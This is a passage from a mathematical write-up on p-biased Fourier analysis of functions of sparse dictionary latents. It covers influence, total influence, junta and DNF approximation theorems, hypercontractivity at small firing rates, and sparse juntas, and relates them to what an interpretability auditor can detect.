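High orders can also come from the choice of output. Suppose each active latent adds 0.095 to the log-odds of some next word. The log-odds is then additive and has degree 1. The odds are the exponential of the log-odds, so each active latent multiplies them by about 1.1. Writing the odds as a product of factors (1 + 0.1y_i) and expanding gives, for all 65,536 latents at p = 1/512, about 49% of the variance at level 1, 32% at level 2 and 19% at higher levels. An auditor would therefore find that interactions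 account for about half the variance when measuring odds, but none when measuring log-odds.

### Parity under both limits

The parity of m latents, which is the product of their x_i = 1 − 2y_i, shows both limits at work in one formula. Substituting y_i = p + √(pq) φ(y_i) turns each factor into

x_i = (1 − 2p) − 2√(pq) φ(y_i).

When we multiply out the product, each latent in S contributes a factor of 4pq to the squared coefficient of S, and each other latent contributes (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4pq. The squared coefficient of a set of size k is therefore (4pq)^k (1 − 4pq)^(m−k). Summing over all sets of each size shows that the weight over levels follows a Binomial(m, 4pq) distribution. Level 0 is the squared mean, so we leave it out when computing shares of the variance.

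At p = 1/2, the coin always lands heads, and all the weight is at level m. At p = 1/512, 4pq is about 0.0078:

| Number of latents in the parity | Average number of them on | Share of variance at level 1 | Mean of the binomial distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 96.5% | 0.078 |
| 128 | 0.25 | 58% | 1.0 |
| 65,536 | 128 | about 10^−220 | 511 |

The parity of ten latents has degree 10 at every firing rate. But at p = 1/512, levels 1 and 2 account for 99.9% of its variance, and level 10 accounts for about one part in 10^20, which is too little to detect the true degree from variance in any feasible sample of text. At the same p, however, the parity of the whole dictionary has an average level of about 511.

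These cases differ in how many of the relevant latents are on at once. On a typical token none of the ten is on, and almost all other tokens have exactly one on. With 128 latents on, every token has many active latents whose effects depend on one another.

This change in the weights makes parities much easier to learn. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) points out that under the uniform measure, a parity of k bits is uncorrelated with any function of fewer than k of them, so a learner that checks inputs one at a time can't tell which ones matter. When the inputs are biased, centring them gives the parity terms at every lower degree, which *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes as converting a single term into a staircase.

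Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, proved that training on sparse inputs first helps a two-layer neural network learn parities. Their data mixes a small fraction of sparse inputs with inputs in which half the bits are on. With the sparse inputs first, the network learns a parity of fixed size in a number of steps roughly proportional to d, the number of input bits. When the examples come in random order and the sparse fraction is below about d^−4, the same network needs at least on the order of d² steps.

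Their proof uses the covariance between the parity and one of its inputs, which is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), where μ = 1 − 2p is the average of x_i. This covariance is zero at p = 1/2 for any k above 1. For ten latents at p = 1/512, it is only 0.0075, but the correlation is 0.31 because the parity and the latent both have small variances.

*Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) extends the idea to other functions that depend on only a few inputs. It proves that if the averages of the inputs are shifted at random, every relevant input typically has a level-1 coefficient that does not shrink as the total number of inputs, d, grows. A two-layer network can then learn any such function from about d² samples.

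The randomness in their result matters because a coefficient can cancel exactly at particular rates. For example, if f = y_1(y_2 − y_3) and latents 2 and 3 fire at the same rate, latent 1 raises the output as often as it lowers it, so its level-1 coefficient is zero whatever that rate is. The coefficient is non-zero whenever the two rates differ. Real latents have different rates, so such exact cancellations should be uncommon, although near-cancellations are still possible.

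### The Poisson limit

As n grows with L fixed, the number of active latents approaches a Poisson distribution with mean L. The natural limit is a Poisson process, a random scattering of points, each representing one active latent. Last and Penrose (2009), in *Poisson process Fock space representation, chaos expansion and covariance inequalities*, proved the version of Parseval's theorem for this process. The level-k weight is the square of the average joint effect of k added points, integrated over all possible positions of those points and divided by k!.

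If the average joint effect is the same J_k for every choice of k points, the integral is L^k J_k² and the level-k weight is exactly L^k J_k²/k!, which does not depend on the firing rate p. A dictionary with twice as many latents, each firing half as often, has the same limit, so sparsity affects the limit only through the number of active latents.

We can check this with parity, whose average joint effect for k points is (−2)^k e^(−2L). Its level-k weight is therefore e^(−4L)(4L)^k/k!. These weights form a Poisson distribution with mean 4L. At L = 128 the mean is 512, compared with the exact value of 511 for the finite dictionary.

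### Influence and its conventions

Influence describes a single latent, while level weights describe groups of a given size. The influence of latent i is the sum of the squared p-biased coefficients over all sets that contain i, so it includes the latent's own effect and every interaction that involves it.

There is an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. Fix all the other latents and let D_i be the output with latent i on minus the output with it off. The output is then a constant plus D_i y_i, and its variance as latent i switches on and off is pq D_i². Averaging over the other latents gives

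Inf_i = pq × (the average of D_i²).

Latent i is pivotal when switching it would change the output. If the output is always 0 or 1, D_i² is 1 when the latent is pivotal and 0 otherwise, so its influence is pq times the probability that it is pivotal. Hatami uses this convention. O'Donnell writes the outputs as −1 and +1, so D_i is ±2 when the latent is pivotal and the influence is 4pq times the same probability. A third convention drops the factor and defines influence as the probability itself.

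At p = 1/2, 4pq equals 1, so the second and third conventions agree and the distinction is easy to overlook. At p = 1/512 they differ by a factor of 128:

| Latent 1, at p = 1/512 | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is pivotal | 0.00195 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Influence with outputs 0 and 1 | 0.0000038 | 0.00195 | 0.00195 |
| Influence with outputs −1 and +1 | 0.000015 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |

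The factor p(1 − p), where p is a latent's firing rate, affects how latents rank by influence only when their rates differ, and it can then decide the ranking. Suppose two latents each raise the output by 1 whenever they fire, but one fires on 10% of tokens and the other on 0.01%. Their influences are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001, a 900-fold difference. The rarer latent would need an effect 30 times as large to have the same influence.

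Ranking latents by influence therefore favours frequent ones, which is useful for explaining ordinary text but not for finding a rare trigger. For the latter, it is better to rank by the average of D_i² without the factor pq, and this average is the same for both of these latents.

The problem remains when influence is defined with absolute values instead of squares, as Young and Pfister (2024) do in *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions*. This version equals 2pq times the average of |D_i|, so it contains the same factor of pq.

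Shapley values, another common way to divide credit among inputs, have a different problem, which is that they mostly measure effects when far more latents are active than usual. O'Donnell shows that the Shapley value of an input is its average effect when p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the whole dictionary, this average gives only 1/256 of its weight to rates below 1/256, and about 80% to rates at which more than 100 times the usual number of latents are active.

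### Total influence and the mean level

Total influence, I, is the sum of the influences of all the latents. A set of size k contributes its squared coefficient once for each of its k members, so

I = W_1 + 2W_2 + 3W_3 + …

The variance is the same sum as the total influence I, but without multiplying each term by the size of its set. Dividing I by the variance therefore gives the mean level, which is the average set size weighted by each set's share of the variance. As p falls from 1/2 to 1/512, the mean level rises from 1.33 to 1.996 for AND, but falls from 2 to 1.004 for XOR and from 10 to 1.04 for the parity of ten latents.

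The mean level is at least 1 and at most the degree. The share of the variance that comes from interactions of any order is at most the mean level minus 1, because every set of two or more latents is at least one level above the minimum. For the parity of ten latents, this limit is 3.6% and the true share is 3.5%.

An auditor could in principle use this bound without testing any pairs of latents, since total influence requires only the effects of switching one latent at a time. Measuring the high levels directly is much harder because the number of tokens needed grows quickly with k. But the bound only limits variance, so there could still be large interactions on rare tokens. A low mean level also doesn't limit how many latents matter, since an OR of thousands of rare latents can have a mean level below 1.4 and depend equally on all of them.

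Last and Penrose give the same inequality for the Poisson limit, where the variance is at most the total influence, with equality only when there are no interactions. They also give a lower bound, which is the total influence minus half the integral, over pairs, of the average squared joint effect. The effects of single and paired changes are therefore enough to bound the variance above and below, whatever the higher-order effects are.

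### The Margulis–Russo formula

The Margulis–Russo formula describes how the average output of a fixed function f changes as p varies continuously. Margulis published it in 1974, and Russo found it independently a few years later, in work on how random systems abruptly change state.

The formula is simplest for monotone functions, in which switching on a latent can change the output from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. AND and OR are monotone and XOR is not. For a monotone function with outputs 0 and 1, let P be the probability that the output is 1. Then

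dP/dp = I/(pq),

which is also the average number of pivotal latents.

To derive it, give each latent its own rate p_i for the moment. With the other latents fixed, the output is its value with latent i off, plus D_i y_i. Taking averages gives

average of f = (average of f with latent i off) + p_i × (average of D_i).

Neither of the averages on the right depends on p_i, because latent i is independent of the others. A small increase in p_i therefore changes the average of f at a rate equal to the average of D_i. If all the rates are equal to p and increase together, these changes add up:

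d(average of f)/dp = Σ (average of D_i), with one term for each latent.

This holds for any real-valued output, monotone or not, and Young and Pfister use it in that form. In the monotone case, D_i is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square. Its average is therefore Inf_i/(pq), and summing over the latents gives the formula.

O'Donnell uses outputs of −1 and +1, which makes total influence four times as large and the divisor 4pq, so the result is the same.

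We can read the formula as a measure of how sensitive an output is to a common change in firing rates. Percentages make this clearer. Multiplying both sides by p/P, and using the fact that I is the mean level times P(1 − P), gives

percentage change in P per 1% change in every firing rate = (mean level) × (1 − P)/q.

If p and P are both small, the last factor is close to 1 and the sensitivity is approximately the mean level. Suppose that a new kind of text makes every latent fire 1% more often. An output that requires any one of two latents becomes about 1% more likely, an output that requires both becomes about 2% more likely, and an output that requires three together becomes about 3% more likely. (This assumes that the function f stays the same. Lowering the encoder's thresholds would also make latents fire more often, but it would change what a firing means.)

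Sensitivity can be much higher when an output depends on many latents. Suppose a warning goes off whenever at least 128 of the 65,536 latents are active. At p = 1/512, it goes off on about 51% of tokens. A latent is pivotal when exactly 127 of the others are active, which has a probability of about 0.035. Multiplying this by p(1 − p) gives each latent an influence of about 0.00007, for a total of 4.5 across all latents. Dividing the total by the variance of 0.25 gives a mean level of 18. If every firing rate rises by 1%, the share of tokens that set off the warning rises by about 4.5 percentage points.

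This function only counts, and its inputs are on just 0.2% of the time, but its variance comes from sets of 18 latents on average. An auditor who listed only single latents and pairs would miss most of that variance, even though the rule can be described in one sentence.

For functions that are not monotone, total influence can overstate the sensitivity, because some latents raise the output while others lower it. With XOR at p = 1/2, both latents are always pivotal, so I/(pq) is 2. But switching either one on raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half, so the true derivative, 2 − 4p, is zero. At p = 1/512 the derivative is 1.992, because the other latent is almost always off and switching one on almost always raises the output. XOR then responds to a change in firing rates almost exactly as OR does.

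## Why low total influence no longer means few relevant latents

When every input is on half the time, a yes/no function with low total influence depends almost entirely on a few of its inputs. An auditor could use those inputs as a shortlist of latents to inspect. This result fails for latents that fire rarely. Mathematicians have proved substitutes in which the shortlist changes from token to token.

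We follow O'Donnell's convention that functions output −1 or +1. A latent's influence is therefore 4pq times the probability that it is pivotal, and a function that outputs each value half the time has variance 1.

### Two theorems for p = 1/2

The influences of n inputs add up to at least the variance, so the largest influence is at least the variance divided by n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that at p = 1/2 the largest influence is at least this bound times a factor of order log n. Ben-Or and Linial had already built a function, Tribes, which shows that no larger factor can be guaranteed. Tribes divides the inputs into groups and outputs yes when every input in at least one group is yes.

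Their method also gives a bound that does not depend on n. In O'Donnell's version, a balanced function with total influence I has an input with influence at least (9/I²) × 9^(−I). If I is 1.39, some input has influence at least about 0.22.

Two yes/no functions are ε-close if they disagree with probability at most ε. Friedgut's 1998 junta theorem shows that a yes/no function with total influence I is ε-close to a junta on at most e^(O(I/ε)) inputs, where O(·) hides a constant factor. These are the inputs whose influence is above some threshold, so an auditor could list them before seeing any token.

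With the constants in O'Donnell's proof, the bound on the junta's size for I = 1.39 and ε = 0.1 is several quadrillion inputs. The theorem is useful mainly because the bound doesn't depend on how many inputs the function has.

### How noise proves them

Both proofs rely on hypercontractivity, a property of random noise. Adding noise to a string keeps each input with probability ρ and otherwise redraws it at rate p. T_ρ f(y) is the average of f over noisy copies of y. Since φ averages to zero on a redrawn input, T_ρ multiplies the coefficient of a set of size k by ρ^k, which shrinks the coefficients of larger sets more.

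For any function, the fourth root of the average of f⁴ is at least the square root of the average of f². It is much larger if f has rare, tall spikes. Hypercontractivity means that enough noise reverses this inequality:

(average of (T_ρ f)⁴)^(1/4) ≤ (average of f²)^(1/2).

Bonami proved around 1970 that at p = 1/2 this holds for every f if ρ is at most 1/√3, or about 0.577.

The proof of the junta theorem applies noise to the effect of a single input i. This effect is half the change in output when i switches, so it is ±1 if i is pivotal and 0 otherwise. If i is pivotal with probability 0.0001, an equivalent form of the inequality implies that noise with ρ = 1/√3 leaves at most √0.0001, or 1%, of the effect's average square. The noise divides a squared coefficient by only 3 for each member of the set other than i, so the sets containing i must have more than four other members on average.

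If an input is rarely pivotal, its influence comes mostly from Fourier coefficients on large sets. When the total influence is low, large sets account for little of the variance. The rarely pivotal inputs therefore contribute very little even when added together, so a junta can leave them out. Few inputs remain, because each has a sizeable influence and the influences add up to only I.

### How the inequality weakens at small p

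Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2023), in *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds*, use f = y_1 to show why the hypercontractive inequality fails for fixed ρ when p is small. This function is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the square root of its average square is √p. With noise it becomes ρy_1 + (1 − ρ)p, and the fourth root of its average fourth power is at least ρp^(1/4). The inequality requires this fourth root to be at most √p, so it can hold only if ρ ≤ p^(1/4), which is 0.210 at p = 1/512.

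Latała and Oleszkiewicz found the exact limit in 2000. O'Donnell gives their formula for all moments above the second, and for fourth moments it simplifies to

ρ = 1/√(1 + 1/√(pq)).

This is 0.577 at p = 1/2 and 0.206 at p = 1/512. It is 0.053 for the dictionary of 16 million latents with an average rate of 1/125,000.

The loss grows exponentially with degree. For a function of degree k, the average of f⁴ is at most ρ^(−4k) times the square of the average of f². At degree 3, the factor ρ^(−4k) is 729 for p = 1/2 and about 175 million for p = 1/512.

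The junta bound also weakens as p shrinks. For general p, O'Donnell gives it as (1/p)^(O(I/ε)). In the running example, 1/p is 2^9 and the dictionary has 2^16 latents, so the bound exceeds the size of the dictionary once the exponent passes 16/9. A balanced function has I of at least 1, so even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent could stay below 16/9 only for ε above 9/16. That is a larger error than the 1/2 a constant function achieves.

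A wider dictionary makes this worse because the bound is a power of 1/p, which equals n/L and so grows with n when L is fixed. The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem weakens similarly, because its extra factor of log n becomes log n / log(1/p). In the running example, that factor falls from 16 to 16/9, ignoring constants.

### An OR of 355 latents

The junta theorem itself is false at small p, so the weak bound is not just the result of a wasteful proof. O'Donnell's simplest counterexample is an OR.

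Suppose 355 latents each fire with probability p = 1/512, and the output is yes when at least one of them fires. All 355 are off with probability (511/512)^355 = 0.4996, so the output is yes on about half of all tokens. A latent is pivotal when the other 354 are off, which has probability 0.5005. Its influence is 4p(1 − p) times that probability, or 0.0039, and the total influence of all 355 is 1.39.

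At p = 1/2, a balanced function with this total influence would have an input with influence of at least 0.22. Here the largest influence is less than 1/50 of that.

Now suppose an approximation can look at only k of the 355 latents. If one of the k is on, the answer is certainly yes. If all k are off, the best guess is no, which is wrong whenever one of the other latents fires. The error is therefore (511/512)^k − (511/512)^355:

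| Latents the approximation can use | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 35 (a tenth of them) | 43% |
| 178 (half) | 21% |
| 262 | 10% |
| 345 | 1% |

Reducing the error to 10% takes about three quarters of the latents. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, while the total influence stays near 1.39.

The proof fails at the step that infers from a latent's low influence that it is rarely pivotal. At p = 1/2 the two are the same. At p = 1/512, each of these latents is pivotal on half of all tokens and has low influence only because it seldom fires. The latents also act through small sets: those containing a given latent have only 0.69 other members on average, weighted by squared coefficient.

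This kind of function could easily occur in practice. A monitor that responds to any of several hundred dangerous chemicals would have this form if each chemical had its own latent.

O'Donnell gives two more counterexamples, in which single inputs are not enough to produce a yes:

- **A run of three.** The inputs sit in a circle, and the output is yes when three neighbours in a row are on. With 65,536 inputs, this happens about half the time at a firing rate near 1/45.
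- **A triangle in a random graph.** Each input is a possible edge, and the output is yes when three edges form a triangle. A graph with 362 vertices has 65,341 possible edges, and it contains a triangle about half the time when p is near 1/224.

All three functions are monotone, and each is an OR of ANDs, also called a DNF (disjunctive normal form). The width of a DNF is the number of inputs in its largest AND, so the OR has width 1 and the other two have width 3.

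A monotone DNF of width w has total influence at most 4w, however many ANDs it contains. When the output is yes, any latent that is on and pivotal must belong to every satisfied AND, so there are at most w such latents. When the output is no, there are none, because switching a latent off cannot produce a yes. The average number of latents that are on and pivotal is therefore at most w. Whether a latent is pivotal does not depend on its own state, so this average equals p times the sum of the pivotal probabilities. Total influence is 4q times this average, so it is at most 4w.

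### Building rare latents from fair coins

Since the theorems hold for fair coins, one might try to build rare latents out of fair coins and apply the theorems to the coins. Keller (2010) studies this approach. At p = 1/512, nine coins replace each latent, which fires when all nine land heads. Every function of the latents then becomes a function of the coins, and its average stays the same.

The drawback is that variance moves to higher levels. The squared coefficient of a single latent spreads equally over the 511 non-empty subsets of its nine coins, only nine of which are single coins. The level-1 weight therefore shrinks by a factor of 511/9, or about 57. For pairs the factor is about 3,200, and for triples about 183,000. An upper bound on the weight for fair coins becomes weaker by the same factor when we translate it back to latents.

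Under this replacement, the OR of 355 latents becomes a Tribes function of 3,195 coins, which outputs yes when at least one group of nine lands all heads. Its total influence is 6.2, up from 1.39. So the counterexample to the junta theorem at small p becomes the function used to show that the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem is the best possible at p = 1/2.

### Shortlists that depend on the token

No fixed shortlist of latents works for the OR, but on any particular token, a short list of the latents that are on is enough to determine the output. That list contains an average of 0.69 latents out of 355.

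Bourgain turned this observation into a general theorem. On a token y, the term for a set S contributes f̂_p(S)φ_S(y) to the output. In O'Donnell's presentation, a latent is notable on y if the squares of the terms containing it add up to more than some threshold. At most e^(O(I/ε)) latents are notable on y, a bound that does not depend on p. If we discard every term that involves a latent that isn't notable, and every term for a set of more than I/ε latents, we lose an average squared weight of at most 2ε.

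For the OR, the square of a latent's single-latent term is 0.998 when the latent is active and 0.0000038 when it is not. The notable latents are therefore the active ones. At p = 1/2, φ² is 1 whether or not a latent is active, so the list of notable latents is the same for every string and we recover Friedgut's theorem.

According to *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026), the OR example also led Friedgut to conjecture in 1999 that every monotone function with total influence at most K is ε-close to a monotone DNF whose width depends only on K and ε. The conjecture is an approximate converse of the 4w bound. Friedgut proved it for graph properties, which stay the same when the vertices are relabelled, and used it to show that several properties of random graphs and hypergraphs appear abruptly as p rises.

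*Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (Liu and Meng, 2026) proves the general case, which had been open for 27 years, with width e^(O((K+1)²/ε²)). A monotone output with low total influence is therefore approximately a list of small combinations of latents, any one of which is enough to make the output true. The theorem limits the size of each combination, but the list can still be very long.

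The conjecture must be restricted to monotone functions. At p = 1/512, every yes/no function of 512 latents has total influence below 4, because each latent's influence is at most 4pq. One such function is the parity of all 512 latents. If it is yes when an even number of them are active, it is yes about 57% of the time. No small group of latents determines the parity, since any other latent could still flip it, and O'Donnell notes that no narrow DNF closely approximates it.

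Hatami's 2012 theorem also covers functions like this, using pseudo-juntas. In a pseudo-junta, each group of latents has a test that depends only on that group and determines whether to reveal it. The output depends only on the revealed latents, and the width is the average number revealed. Parity is a pseudo-junta of width 1, since we can reveal the latents that are on and count them.

Hatami proved that any yes/no function with total influence at most K is ε-close to a pseudo-junta of width e^(O(K³/ε³)). Conversely, a yes/no pseudo-junta of width k has total influence at most 4k. Hatami's approximation need not be monotone even when the original function is. Liu and Meng found a way to make it monotone.

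A pseudo-junta is a much looser description than a junta. O'Donnell points out that whether a function is a pseudo-junta depends on the probability distribution as well as on the function. *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF’s* (2017) contrasts this case with functions whose total influence is almost as small as possible. For those, the aim is to show something much more specific, that the function is close to one of the extremal examples. At small p, these include the AND of a few latents.

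None of these bounds is small enough to help with the running example. Revealing every active latent describes any function of the dictionary exactly and has width 128. Hatami's bound improves on this only if its exponent is below 4.9, but for the OR with ε = 0.1, K³/ε³ is about 2,700.

The DNF theorem has the same difficulty. Any monotone function is an OR of ANDs, and dropping every AND wider than 162 changes the output only on tokens with more than 162 active latents, which make up fewer than one token in 500. To improve on a width of 162, the exponent in Liu and Meng's bound would have to be about 5, but for the OR it is in the hundreds even if the hidden constant is 1. So these theorems describe the form of low-influence functions, but they don't yet give an auditor a usable list length.

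### Functions that no small group controls

The hypercontractive inequality failed for the single latent y_1 because one rare event accounts for all of its variance. Keevash and colleagues call a function global if it does not depend on a rare event in this way, and they proved a hypercontractive inequality for global functions that does not weaken as p shrinks.

Their condition uses the generalised influence of a set S of latents, which is the average of the squared joint effect of S when the other latents fire at rate p. This average is not multiplied by a factor of pq, so a rare combination with a large effect has high generalised influence. The generalised influence of the empty set is the average of f².

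Suppose that for some number β, every set's generalised influence is at most β times the average of f². Then, for every p up to 1/2,

(average of (T_{1/5} f)⁴)^(1/4) ≤ β^(1/4) × (average of f²)^(1/2).

The noise level of 1/5 is the same for every p. But β cannot be below 1, because the condition includes the empty set. At p = 1/512, Latała and Oleszkiewicz's constant of 0.206 is already slightly better than 1/5 and holds for every function. The new inequality becomes an improvement only when p falls below about 1/575, and for the dictionary of 16 million latents the comparison is 0.2 against 0.053. (A more detailed inequality in the same paper allows ρ = 0.289, so it can also help at p = 1/512.)

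Checking latents one at a time does not establish the condition. The generalised influence of S is (pq)^(−|S|) times the sum of the squared coefficients over all sets containing S, so adding a latent to S can multiply it by as much as 1/(pq). This factor is 4 at p = 1/2 but 513 at p = 1/512.

Keevash and colleagues illustrate the problem with y_1y_2 + y_3y_4 + …, which counts how many of a list of separate pairs fire together. The table compares it with four yes/no functions, coded as 1 and 0. Each of the last two columns gives the generalised influence divided by the average of f²:

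| Function at p = 1/512 | Average of f² | One latent | One pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 fires | 0.00195 | 512 | 0 |
| Latents 1 and 2 both fire | 0.0000038 | 512 | 262,144 |
| Number of firing pairs, out of 32,768 separate pairs | 0.14 | 0.014 | 7.1 |
| At least one of 355 latents fires | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| At least 128 of 65,536 latents fire | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For the third function, we use one of the listed pairs. Its single latents look harmless, but its pairs do not.

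The last function is the most global of the five. Switching on any one latent raises its probability by only about 3.5 percentage points, because the function depends on so many others. Very large sets would still break the condition as stated, so in practice researchers apply the theorem to the low-degree part of a function, where every set larger than the degree has zero generalised influence.

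For monotone yes/no functions, an equivalent test is easier to picture. It checks whether forcing any small group of latents on makes a yes much more likely. Keevash and colleagues prove that the generalised influences of all groups of up to r latents are small if and only if forcing any such group on has little effect on the probability of a yes. The OR fails this test because forcing a single latent on raises that probability from 50% to 100%.

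Keller, Lifshitz and Marcus (2023), in *Sharp Hypercontractivity for Global Functions*, improved the inequality for high moments. They require that fixing any k inputs, on or off, raises the root mean square of f by at most a factor of r^k. Then the m-th root of the average of |T_ρ f|^m is no larger than the root mean square of f, provided that ρ is at most (log m)/(32rm). At p = 1/512, the OR meets their condition with r = 1.42, whereas a single latent requires r = 22.6.

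In their result, high moments can grow like m/log m, as they do for a Poisson variable, which is faster than the √m growth for a bell curve or for linear functions of fair inputs. The faster growth is natural for a dictionary because the number of active latents is close to Poisson. An output that depends on many rare latents can therefore have more extreme values than a bell curve with the same variance.

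### What low total influence still gives an auditor

Bourgain also proved a result about monotone functions that are neither almost always yes nor almost always no. If the total influence is at most K, then forcing on some group of O(K) latents raises the probability of a yes by at least e^(−O(K²)). Keevash and colleagues improved this bound to e^(−O(K)), which is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent. For the OR, forcing on any one of the 355 latents is enough.

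They also proved a version for outputs that are rarely yes. Let P be the probability of a yes, and suppose that p times the average number of pivotal latents, divided by P, is less than K, for some K of at least 1. When P is small, this ratio is almost exactly the mean level. Then forcing on some group of at most CK latents makes the probability of a yes at least e^(−CK), where C is a fixed constant. This lower bound does not depend on P or n, and the function need not be monotone.

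At p = 1/512, an AND of three latents is yes on only one token in 134 million, but forcing on all three makes a yes certain. Its mean level is just under 3. Searching ordinary text for such a behaviour would be impractical, but the theorem guarantees that forcing on some small group of latents makes any rare behaviour with a low mean level more likely. The theorem does not identify the group, and the dictionary contains about 47 trillion possible triples.

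## What low-degree yes/no functions look like when inputs are rare

The theorems on low total influence limit how many latents each combination contains, but not how many combinations there are. A stronger assumption limits both. If almost all of a yes/no output's weight is on sets of at most d latents, for some small d, then a polynomial with relatively few on/off terms matches the output on almost every token.

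From here on, yes is 1 and no is 0. An output is ε-close to degree d if its weights at levels above d add up to at most ε. Equivalently, the best polynomial of degree at most d approximates the output with an average squared error of at most ε.

### Low degree at p = 1/2

Nisan and Szegedy proved in 1994 that a yes/no function of exact degree d depends on at most d2^(d−1) inputs. *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables* (Wellens, 2019) summarises their argument, which uses influence at p = 1/2. An input's influence is the probability that switching it changes the output. The total influence is at most d, because no set with a non-zero coefficient has more than d members. Switching an input changes the output by a polynomial of degree at most d − 1 in the other inputs, and if that polynomial isn't zero everywhere, it is non-zero on at least 1/2^(d−1) of all strings. Every relevant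 input therefore has influence at least 1/2^(d−1), so there are at most d2^(d−1) of them.

Nisan and Szegedy's bound on the number of relevant inputs is 1 at degree d = 1, 4 at d = 2 and 12 at d = 3. *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks, 2018) improved the bound to 6.614 × 2^d and constructed functions of degree d with 3 × 2^(d−1) − 2 relevant inputs. At d = 2 these functions have 4 relevant inputs, so Nisan and Szegedy's bound is exact there. *A Survey of Cameron-Liebler Sets and Low Degree Boolean Functions* (2024) gives a smaller constant, 4.394, but Nisan and Szegedy's bound is still better up to d = 8.

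Since degree does not depend on p, this theorem holds at any firing rate. A yes/no output of exact degree 3 depends on at most 12 of the 65,536 latents. But exact low degree is a strong requirement, because the OR of m latents has degree m, however rarely they fire.

Approximate low degree is a more realistic assumption than exact low degree, but it depends on p because closeness is averaged over inputs. For p = 1/2, Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved in 2002 that a yes/no function ε-close to degree 1 is O(ε)-close to a function of at most one input. An example with two inputs shows why. If each adds 1 to the output, their four on/off settings give 0, 1, 1 and 2. At p = 1/2 the output is 2 a quarter of the time, but a yes/no function can only output 0 or 1.

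Kindler and Safra extended this to every degree d. At p = 1/2, a yes/no function ε-close to degree d is O(ε)-close to a yes/no function of exact degree d, which is a junta by Nisan and Szegedy's theorem. They also gave a version for other values of p, in which the junta may have on the order of 1/p^(4d) inputs. For d = 1 and p = 1/512, 1/p^(4d) is about 69 billion, roughly a million times the size of the dictionary.

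### A sum of 26 rare latents

When latents fire rarely, their sum rarely reaches 2. At p = 1/512, for example, the sum y_1 + … + y_26 is 0 on 95.0% of tokens, 1 on 4.8%, and 2 or more on only about 0.12%. The sum has degree 1 and is almost always 0 or 1, yet it depends on all 26 latents.

Rounding the sum to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives the OR of the 26 latents, which has a weight of only 0.0011 above level 1. The best single latent differs from the OR on 4.8% of tokens, about 42 times that weight. The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem therefore doesn't hold here with a modest constant, since that would require some single latent to match the OR almost perfectly. Leaving out even one of the 26 latents causes an error on 0.19% of tokens, more than the 0.12% on which the sum differs from the OR.

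Filmus (2014) proved in *Friedgut-Kalai-Naor theorem for slices of the Boolean cube* that ORs like this are the only new possibility at degree 1. If a yes/no function is ε-close to degree 1 at some p ≤ 1/2, either the function or its negation is O(ε)-close to an OR of at most max(1, O(√ε/p)) latents. The constants do not depend on p.

Counting pairs shows where √ε/p comes from. Among m latents there are about m²/2 pairs, and each pair fires together on a fraction p² of tokens, so the sum fails on a fraction of roughly m²p²/2. Keeping this below a constant times ε limits m to the order of √ε/p, which is about 17 for the 26 latents. If ε is below a small multiple of p² (here p² = 0.0000038), the sum can't include a second latent, and we recover the original theorem.

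### Sparse juntas

Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2024), in *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube*, proved the corresponding theorem for every d. If a yes/no function f is ε-close to degree d at some p ≤ 1/2, then there is a polynomial g of degree d whose rounding to 0 or 1 is O(ε)-close to f. For some constant C that depends only on d, the polynomial satisfies three conditions:

- g is 0 or 1 on every pattern with at most d latents on.
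- For any set T of latents and any number e, at most C/p^e of the non-zero on/off terms of g consist of T and exactly e other latents.
- At most Cε/p^e patterns with e latents on are minimal failures. A minimal failure is a pattern on which g is neither 0 nor 1, although g is 0 or 1 on every pattern we can reach by switching some of its latents off.

Conversely, rounding any polynomial that meets these conditions gives a function O(ε)-close to degree d, so the theorem describes all such functions up to constants.

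The condition on patterns with at most d latents makes every coefficient c(S) a whole number, because c(S) is an alternating sum of values that are all 0 or 1. Half of these values are added and half are subtracted, so c(S) lies between −2^(|S|−1) and 2^(|S|−1). For a pair, c(S) can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and it is −2 for XOR. In an earlier example, 65,535 joint effects of −0.01 together reversed the sign of a latent's average effect. Interactions that small cannot occur in g, where every nonzero interaction has a size of at least 1, the difference between no and yes.

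The limit on the number of terms can be stated by treating each non-zero term of g as an edge that joins the latents in it. These edges form a hypergraph, because each can join from one to d latents rather than exactly two as in an ordinary graph. The hypergraph's branching factor is the smallest number ρ such that, for every set T of latents and every e, at most ρ^e edges consist of T and e further latents. The theorem shows that g has a branching factor of O(1/p), and a polynomial of degree d with this property is a sparse junta.

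A term with e latents is on with probability p^e, and g has at most C/p^e terms of that size, so on average at most C of them are on at once. Adding over the sizes from 0 to d gives at most (d + 1)C active terms per token on average, whatever p and n are. The same holds on tokens where some given set T fires, because the limit also covers the terms that contain T. A single latent therefore can't activate hundreds of interactions every time it fires.

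A sparse junta can still depend on the whole dictionary. Suppose the output is yes when both latents fire in at least one of the 32,768 separate pairs from the previous section, which happens on about 12% of tokens. The number of firing pairs is a polynomial of degree 2 that equals 0 or 1 on 99.3% of tokens, and its branching factor is only 181, because 181² is about 32,768. The list of pairs describes the output completely, but no shortlist of latents could, because the output depends on every latent.

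The on/off expansion and rounding are both essential here. In the p-biased expansion, the same count of firing pairs has a non-zero coefficient for each of the 65,536 single latents as well as for the pairs. Without rounding, the on/off expansion of the OR of 26 latents has 67 million non-zero terms, while the sum that rounds to the OR has 26.

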